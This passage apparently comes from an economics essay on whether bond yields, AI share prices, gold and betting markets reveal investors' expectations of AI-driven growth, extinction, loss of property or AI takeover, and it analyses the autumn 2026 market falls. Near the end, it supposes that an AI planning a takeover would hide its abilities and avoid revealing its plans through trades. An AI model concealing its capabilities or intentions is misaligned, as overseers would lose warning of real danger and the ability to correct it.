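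Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, extended the test to open models, which anyone can download and modify. Most of the models in the original list were closed, meaning that their makers keep the inner workings private. Long-term yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around 24 closed releases and rose by about as much around 23 open ones, so the combined effect was close to zero. Investors might think that open models spread the gains more widely, but both kinds use similar technology, and Björkegren accepts that the release dates may have coincided with other news. These studies are weak evidence that investors take transformative AI seriously, and they provide no evidence that investors fear it.

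### When growth does not make money less valuable

The formula assumes that people who spend more get less from an extra dollar. Nicholas Decker disputes this in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, a post on the blog Marginal Revolution. Growth can bring better goods as well as more of the same ones. If AI makes a dollar buy far better things in 2045 than it does today, people should save for 2045, and interest rates could fall. For example, someone who expected a drug that would add twenty healthy years to their life would have good reason to save for it.

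Chow and colleagues accept this exception and add another, in which people care only about how their spending compares with everyone else's. If AI made everyone ten times richer, nobody would then feel less need of money. But they point out that the risk of extinction would raise rates in both cases, because people can't enjoy better goods if they are dead. If Decker is right, low real rates are still evidence that investors don't expect AI to kill everyone, but not that they doubt it will bring fast growth.

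Uncertainty about who will benefit from AI can also lower the real interest rate. Suppose an investor sees even odds of being 30% richer or 20% poorer next year, an average gain of 5%. If the 5% gain were certain, the formula would give a real rate of about 6%. With the uncertainty, it gives almost exactly zero, because the investor wants savings in case they end up poorer. Many people could see AI this way, expecting the world to become richer but not knowing whether they will keep their jobs.

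Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, built a model around this worry, and Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes it. In the model, AI that can do most human work raises growth from 2% to 11% a year, yet the safe interest rate falls to near zero and the extra return on shares over safe bonds rises from 6% to more than 20%. Andrews and Farboodi's explanation is that the gains go to people who own risky assets, while those who set the price of safe bonds may lose wages and become poorer.

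Chow and colleagues anticipated the point about inequality. They argue that wealthy investors have the most influence on prices, so interest rates should rise if the rich expect to become much richer, whatever happens to everybody else. The disagreement is over whether the investors who set the price of government bonds also own a large share of the companies that would profit from AI. If they do, rates should rise, though very rich people tend to save a larger part of their income, and their savings could push rates back down.

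### A race for wealth

*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion with an earlier model. In this model, AI takes over all human work on the day it arrives, and the wages that people used to earn go to whoever controls the AI. Each household's share of this AI labour is proportional to its wealth on that day, so a household that is 10% richer than another gets 10% more.

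Everyone therefore tries to get ahead before AI arrives. Households in the model initially save about 80% of output, which Maresca admits is extreme. Since they all do the same, nobody gains on anybody else, and they would all be better off if they could agree to stop. The table shows first-year real interest rates under two sets of forecasts for when AI will arrive.

| Forecast of arrival | Race for wealth? | One-year rate | 30-year rate |
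|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | No | 3.1% | 7.2% |
| Cotra | Yes | 9.9% | 12.2% |
| Metaculus (sooner) | No | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| Metaculus (sooner) | Yes | 16.3% | 12.5% |

More saving normally lowers interest rates, but in this model they rise because only productive capital, such as factories and machines, counts towards a household's share of AI labour. A household that lends money gives up the chance to buy capital with it, so it wants a high rate in return.

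The prediction of higher rates depends mostly on this assumption. If government bonds counted as wealth in the race for control of AI, as factories do, lenders would not fall behind and would need no extra compensation. The additional saving would then push rates down. In a real race, a person with a million dollars in bonds could probably sell them and buy shares in an AI company within a day, unless bond prices had already collapsed or the company was not for sale. Low real rates are good evidence against the race as Maresca describes it, but they are compatible with a race in which every kind of wealth counts.

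### Would people facing doom spend more?

The argument that the risk of extinction would raise interest rates also depends on how people behave when they fear it. There is very little direct evidence on this. Surveys from the end of the Cold War linked fear of nuclear war to lower saving, but other research has mostly dealt with individuals who expect to die early.

In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education when a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. In another study, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which reduces life expectancy to around 60, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These findings fit the theory, but people can leave their savings to their children and not their education, so someone with a short time to live might study less and still save as much as before. The prospect of extinction would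 also remove the motive to save for children, so it could reduce saving by more than an individual illness does.

People may also have little to gain by changing their plans. A household with $3 million to spend over thirty years, and no interest on its savings, could spend $100,000 a year. If it learns that there is a 50% chance that everyone will die in five years' time, and s is 1, its best plan is to spend about $171,000 a year for the first five years and $86,000 a year after that. But switching to this plan benefits the household only as much as spending about 4.5% more every year under the old plan would. Many people would not accept halving their spending after five years for that, particularly if they thought the warning might be mistaken.

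If most savers ignore the danger, rates rise by less than the formula predicts. Chow and colleagues answer that ordinary households need not notice the danger, as long as professional investors notice it and trade on it.

### Betting on rates for thirty years

An investor who thinks real interest rates are too low can bet against long-term government bonds by selling borrowed ones. Chow and colleagues estimate that a rise of three percentage points in real rates would cut the price of a fund of long-dated TIPS (inflation-protected US government bonds) by about 60%. They estimate that betting against US government bonds could earn around $1 trillion, and doubt that professional investors would pass up so large a profit.

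The bet pays off as soon as other investors change their minds, so nobody has to wait thirty years. But nobody knows when that will happen, and until then the investor must keep paying interest on the borrowed bonds. If yields fall first, lenders may demand more security than the investor can provide. Fund managers, who must answer to clients for poor results, cannot easily hold such a bet for a decade. The buyers on the other side include pension funds and insurers, which need long-term bonds to match payments they have promised, whatever they think of the yield.

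Anybody who made this bet at the end of 2022 has done well. The rise in real yields from 1.6% to 2.97% would have cut the price of a bond that pays out in twenty years by roughly a quarter. But AI may not be the reason, since wars and government borrowing can explain the rise without it.

The bet also fails if extinction comes before yields rise, for example because an AI takes over within days. Borrowing to spend now would still make sense, but few households can borrow for thirty years at anything like the government's rate. The people most afraid of extinction therefore have little influence on the interest rate that is supposed to reflect their fear.

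## What prices can show when ownership itself may end

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's interest rate model includes only two outcomes of transformative AI, great riches and extinction. A takeover could also leave people alive but holding bonds that nobody repays, or with their savings but no say in how the world is run. Investors who feared the last two outcomes would push bond yields in opposite directions.

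### Four outcomes

If AI kills everybody, no claim on future payments has any value, and neither does anything else.

People might instead survive but lose what they own. New rulers, human or AI, could repudiate debts, cancel shares and take land. Owners would then be like Tsarist bondholders in 1918, except that there might be no foreign government left to ask for help.

Ownership could also survive while control passes to AI systems. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes companies and governments replacing people one task at a time because AI is cheaper or better, without any AI system trying to seize power. Disempowerment means that most people lose control over their future, whether or not they survive. In the milder version, people stay rich through shares or government payments and the economy booms by the usual measures, while AI systems make more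 of the decisions. In the harsher version, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to buy necessities in an economy that looks wealthy.

Finally, a small group could use AI to take power. A coup normally needs soldiers and officials, who may refuse orders. As Kulveit and colleagues point out, even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces. The researcher Tom Davidson and two colleagues warned in a 2025 report that AI could remove this obstacle by doing these people's work. The fate of property would then depend on the new rulers and on who the owners are. The Bolsheviks took almost everything, but Pinochet's coup made shareholders in Santiago richer.

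### The effect on a safe bond

Consider a one-year bond that pays 1. If investors see no danger and the safe yield is r, it costs 1/(1 + r). Now add a hazard h, the chance that one of these events happens during the year. If it does, the owner recovers only R. Money may also matter more to the owner afterwards than before, because the owner is poorer. Call this ratio M. The bond is then worth:

[(1 − h) + h × R × M] / (1 + r)

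When h is small, the yield therefore rises by about:

h(1 − R × M)

If M is 1, this reduces to h(1 − R), the ordinary formula for a risky bond. M is larger than 1 for people the event makes poorer. Under Chow and colleagues' assumption about savers, someone who can spend only a quarter as much as before values an extra dollar four times as highly, so M is 4.

The table shows the effect of a 2% yearly hazard on the yield of a government bond.

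| What investors fear or hope for | R | M | Change in yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody dies | no use to anyone | – | +2 points |
| People survive, the bond is void | 0 | any | +2 points |
| New rulers pay a quarter, owners are four times as needy | 0.25 | 4 | 0 |
| The bond pays in full, owners are four times as needy | 1 | 4 | −6 points |
| The bond pays in full, owners spend ten times as much | 1 | 0.1 | +1.8 points |

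A fall of six percentage points would turn a real yield of 3% into −3%. Investors would accept a sure loss in ordinary years to have some money in the terrible ones.

Fear of losing the bonds and fear of needing the money more can cancel out in bond yields. Suppose investors see a 3% chance each year that their bonds become void, and a 1% chance that the bonds keep paying but investors need the money four times as much. The first adds 3 points to the yield and the second takes 3 points off, so the yield doesn't move, even though investors see about a one in three chance of one disaster or the other within ten years. A steady yield therefore doesn't rule out either fear.

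This use of M comes from rare-disaster models, which Thomas Rietz proposed in 1988 and Robert Barro developed in 2006 to explain why shares have earned so much more than safe bonds. The ordinary ups and downs of the economy seem too small to justify the gap. They argued that investors allow for a small chance of a collapse on the scale of the Great Depression or a world war. Investors accept a low yield on a safe bond because it still pays in such a collapse, when money matters most. They demand a higher return on shares because shares would lose much of their value.

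These models suggest that the gap between the returns investors require on shares and on bonds can separate two fears whose effects on bond returns cancel out. Suppose shares lose half their value in the 1% event that leaves owners four times as needy. The required return then falls by 3 points on bonds but only 1 point on shares, so the gap widens by 2 points. The 3% chance that all claims become void raises both returns equally and does not change the gap. Chow and colleagues make the same point about extinction, in which holders of shares and bonds both lose everything.

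An observer could therefore detect fear of poverty in the gap between the returns investors require on shares and on bonds, and then work out how much fear that claims would become void was hidden in the bond yield. In practice nobody can observe the required return on shares, because it depends on the profits investors expect. Economists' estimates of it differ by several percentage points even in quiet years.

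### AI shares as insurance

High prices for AI companies' shares may reflect investors' fear as well as their optimism. If AI takes people's jobs, its owners gain, so a worker who holds AI shares has some protection. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models this motive.

In the model, a sudden improvement in AI can happen in any year. Total output rises by half, but the typical household's share of it halves, so the household cuts its spending by 25%. The AI companies' part of all dividends rises from 15% to 32%, so their payouts more than triple just when the household is poorest. The household is so averse to risk that a dollar matters about three times as much to it after the event. By the formula above, a 1% yearly chance of such an event would lower the yield on a safe bond by about 2 points.

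| Chance of the event each year | Chance that it kills everyone | Price of AI shares, in years of dividends | Price of other shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 |

A 1% chance of the event makes AI shares twice as expensive as others relative to their dividends. The risk of extinction reduces this premium, because people who die can't benefit from the insurance the shares provide. The risk that a government or an AI system will seize the companies should reduce it in the same way. Expensive AI shares are therefore weak evidence that their buyers expect to keep what they own.

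High prices for AI shares are only weak evidence because they could reflect nothing more than expected profits. Chen compares the Nasdaq, which contains many technology companies, with the S&P 500. The Nasdaq has risen about 50% more since 2015, but part of that reflects faster earnings growth, and many of its companies have little to do with AI. The model's prices are also very sensitive to its assumptions. If output rose tenfold and the household kept only a twentieth of its former share, its spending would halve, and in the model buyers would want AI shares at any price.

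AI agents wrote most of the paper from Chen's outline and tests. Chen reports that one of its results is wrong as stated, but that result concerns whether households would vote to stop AI and does not affect the share prices.

Much of the wealth that AI might create is also not for sale, because founders and early investors hold large stakes and some of the companies that would profit most may not exist yet. Chow and colleagues add that a company might promise to give away profits above some limit. Share prices in New York can therefore fail to reflect both the gains and the danger.

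### Land, gold and bets

Land could become far more valuable if AI can do human work but can't make more land. The harsher version of gradual disempowerment also implies expensive land, because AI systems would be competing for it. But Chow and colleagues note that higher interest rates and the risk of extinction both lower land prices. A plot whose rent is 4% of its price loses a fifth of its value if buyers start to demand 5%. Land also can't be hidden or moved, so its owner depends on courts and police more than the owners of most other assets do.

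If people feared that their financial claims would become void but expected to go on trading with one another, the price of gold should rise relative to that of inflation-linked government bonds. Both protect against inflation, but only the bonds depend on the government continuing to pay. Fear of extinction would give nobody a reason to prefer gold, so this comparison is one of the few that could distinguish the two fears. Gold is a noisy measure, though, because investors sell it when they need cash, central banks buy it for their own reasons, and a new ruler can confiscate it. In 1933 the American government ordered people to hand in most of their gold at a fixed price.

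The price of a bet on an AI takeover is a poor guide to its probability, because winners might not be paid. Suppose someone thinks a takeover has a 20% chance of happening within ten years, and that the betting site would have only a 10% chance of being able to pay out afterwards. They should offer no more than 2 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the takeover happens in that time.

Sceptics have little reason to correct the price either. They would have to buy the opposite contract, which pays $1 if no takeover happens, and leave the money on the site for ten years. If safe bonds yield 5% and the site pays no interest, even someone certain that no takeover will happen should pay at most 61 cents for that contract. The takeover contract could therefore stay anywhere between 2 and 39 cents without giving either side a reason to trade.

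Bets on events that would precede a takeover avoid this problem, because the courts and the betting site would still be there. Examples are a government order to stop training a model, or an AI system that escapes its developer's control and is then shut down. Their prices would measure the danger only indirectly, since such events could also lead to stricter rules that prevent a takeover.

### What markets did in the autumn of 2026

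On the weekend of 12 and 13 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for a deliberate, worldwide slowdown in AI development. *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (Choe, 2026) reports his warning that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. Investors had rarely heard so direct a warning from people who sell AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the call for a slowdown.

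On the Monday, AI shares fell. Nvidia lost 3.4%, and SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, lost 10.7% in Tokyo. Altman had also said that OpenAI would probably not sell shares to the public until 2027, which hurt SoftBank regardless of any danger from AI. The S&P 500 fell by only 0.5%, and more of its shares rose than fell. Software companies that investors had expected AI to undercut did especially well, with Autodesk rising 7.8% and Intuit 5.5%.

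These prices suggest that investors expected slower progress in AI, which would hurt the makers of AI chips and help companies that compete with AI. If investors had become more afraid of a takeover, nearly all shares should have fallen. A share worth 33 times its yearly dividend loses about 3% if investors raise their estimate of the yearly chance of losing everything by 0.1 percentage points. Even if fear of a takeover caused the whole fall in the S&P 500, that estimate would have risen by less than 0.02 percentage points.

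The evidence from government bonds is similar. The yield on ten-year American bonds briefly passed 5% that Monday and ended at 4.98%, up from 4.96% the Friday before. Choe attributes the high yields to oil prices, inflation and government debt. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) likewise links a 30-year yield of 5.38% to inflation.

However, the warning may have moved the odds in both directions, because it gave investors reason to think AI more dangerous and also to expect companies or governments to act. In Chen's model, AI shares could also fall because people had become less afraid. If investors held the shares as insurance against losing their jobs to AI, a slowdown would make that insurance less valuable.

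AI shares fell much further over the next two months.

| 2026 | News that day | S&P 500 | Nasdaq |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 September | AI company chiefs call for a slowdown | −0.5% | −0.6% |
| 22 October | Worries about the cost of financing AI | −1.4% during the day | −2.8% during the day |
| 30 October | Intel loses 28.6% in one day | −1.8% | −2.9% |
| 5 November | Democrats' gains in the midterm elections; worries about AI financing | −4.4% | −5.5% |

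News reports linked these falls to money and politics. AP's *Wall Street steadies following jarring drops for AI stocks worldwide* (2026) reported that investors in mid-October worried about how long the AI boom would last. A week later, according to AP's *Worldwide drops for AI stocks send Wall Street toward its worst day* (2026), they worried about the cost of borrowing to build data centres and the high price of the shares.

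On 5 November an index of chip makers' shares fell as much as 11.2%, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). The cost of insuring the debt of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, reached a record. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could threaten about 30% of the data-centre capacity that America was expected to add in 2028. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) connects the fall to voters' rejection of data centres two days earlier.

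Some fear of AI probably reached prices this way. AP's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) says that voters of all parties were wary of AI and disliked the higher power bills that data centres cause. But investors reacted to the votes because of the threat to the companies' growth. None of these reports mentions investors selling because they expected AI to take over.

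On 15 October the ten-year bond yield fell by 0.09 points to 5.10% despite two reports of high inflation, whereas fear of extinction or of claims becoming void would predict a rise. Yardeni (2026), in *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*, attributes the fall to doubts about whether AI investment would be profitable, which lowered expectations of growth. He cites the research firm Gartner's estimate that operators of AI data centres need $8.5 trillion of revenue by 2030 to earn a healthy return and are likely to get $3.6 trillion.

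The newsletter writer Waters (2026) reports in *The AI Collapse Is Here* that the yield fell from 5.365% on 7 October to about 4.93% on 30 October. The yield alone can't show which of several changes in investors' expectations caused the fall. They may have lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of extinction, or of their claims becoming void, by about 0.4 percentage points. Or they may have become more worried about an event in which their bonds still pay and extra money is worth four times as much to them, which would require raising its yearly chance by about 0.15 points. The simplest explanation is that they expected slower growth, lower inflation or lower official interest rates.

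Waters adds that gold fell by 3.3% on 30 October, so investors were not rushing into the one asset that would be useful if claims became void. But gold had also fallen at the start of the war with Iran, and a single day's fall may only mean that investors needed cash.

### Would property survive?

Investors who pay high prices for AI shares assume that the shares will still entitle them to something after AI has changed the economy. There are good arguments for this assumption. People who take power usually want a working economy and know that ownership is part of how it works. Pinochet's government gave many companies back to their owners, and West Germany resumed payment on bonds that Hitler's government had stopped paying.

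The economist Robin Hanson has argued that AI systems would need laws to deal with one another, and that breaking those laws to rob people would endanger the AI systems' own property. This argument is strongest if there are many AI systems of similar power, because a single dominant AI, or a small group that controls one, would have no rivals to reassure.

Letting people keep their property might also take few resources. After twenty years of 30% annual growth, everything people own today would amount to about half a percent of the economy. This fits the milder scenario of Kulveit and colleagues, in which people keep their capital and lose only their influence.

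Kulveit and colleagues reply that states and markets have served people because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. They point to "rentier states", which live on oil or similar income and depend less on their citizens' consent. Past governments that seized property and revoked rights still relied on people to run the economy and the army, which limited the harm and helped end the worst regimes. A government that relied on AI for revenue and policing would have less reason to keep its promises. Its laws might also become too complicated for owners to use without an AI to interpret them.

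The argument from cheapness is weaker for land and energy than for bonds. AI can increase the output of most things much faster than it can increase the supply of land, so the property people need to live may be what AI systems most want. But even friendly governments have repaid lenders in money that bought less than expected, as Britain and the United States did through wartime inflation.

Property rights would plausibly survive a gradual transition with many competing AI systems, at least on paper and for some years. If one group or one AI suddenly seized power, owners would depend on the goodwill of a ruler that didn't need them. Neither claim can be tested on past prices, because every government so far has needed people.

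### What past owners could fall back on

The owners in the earlier cases usually had someone who might help them recover their losses. Belgium's government returned and paid its bondholders, a coup backed by foreign powers restored part of Anglo-Iranian's property, and holders of Russian bonds had several possible rescuers. If a takeover were worldwide, no outside power could restore the old owners, and their claims would be worth whatever the new rulers chose to pay.

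Hope of rescue held up the prices of Tsarist bonds. It could not do the same before a worldwide takeover unless investors wrongly expected help, so some prices would be easier to interpret. A coup confined to one country would be more like the Russian case.

One of the best tests in the historical record is to compare threatened borrowers with unthreatened ones. In September 1939, yields in Stockholm rose far more on Finnish bonds than on Swedish ones, which showed that investors thought Finland was in more danger. The same comparison would work for an AI-assisted coup in one country. If America were at risk and Switzerland were not, American yields should rise relative to Swiss ones. If every country were in danger, observers would have to compare assets, such as gold and bonds, instead of countries.

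Comparing claims of different lengths would work better for AI. If investors thought that AI might make claims void, but not before 2040, yields on thirty-year bonds should rise while those on ten-year bonds barely change, much as approaching abolition in Brazil lowered the prices of younger enslaved people most. The comparison could detect slow disempowerment if it threatened the claims themselves. The risk of a sudden takeover that might come in any year would raise yields of all lengths by about the same amount, so the comparison would not detect it. Fear of poverty could also hide the signal, as it can for a single bond.

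Investors had months of public warning before the wars of 1939 and 2022. Warnings about AI have been public too, some of them from the people who build the systems. But investors in 2022 could count Russian battalions near the border, and the build-up had an obvious end point. There is no agreed measure of how close an AI system is to being able to take power. An AI planning to do so would also have reason to hide its abilities, so the crisis could come with little warning, as in July 1914.

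Anyone who bought United Fruit shares on inside knowledge could collect any profits in New York whatever happened in Guatemala. People planning to use AI for a coup in the United States would have to trust that the exchange and their brokers would survive it. If they expected to control the courts afterwards, they might quietly buy shares in companies they meant to favour. If AI systems planned the takeover themselves, there might be no human insiders, and an AI that traded on its plans would risk revealing them.

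Historians can tell how badly investors underestimated the losses in 1914 and 2022 because some markets stayed open or later reopened. A takeover that ended ownership might leave no later prices, so nobody would learn how wrong the earlier ones had been.

Investors would also have no previous AI takeover to learn from, whereas London's money managers in the late 1930s remembered 1914, so disaster myopia would make lenders undercharge for the risk. A smaller disaster caused by AI might lead them to charge more, as long as it left the markets open.
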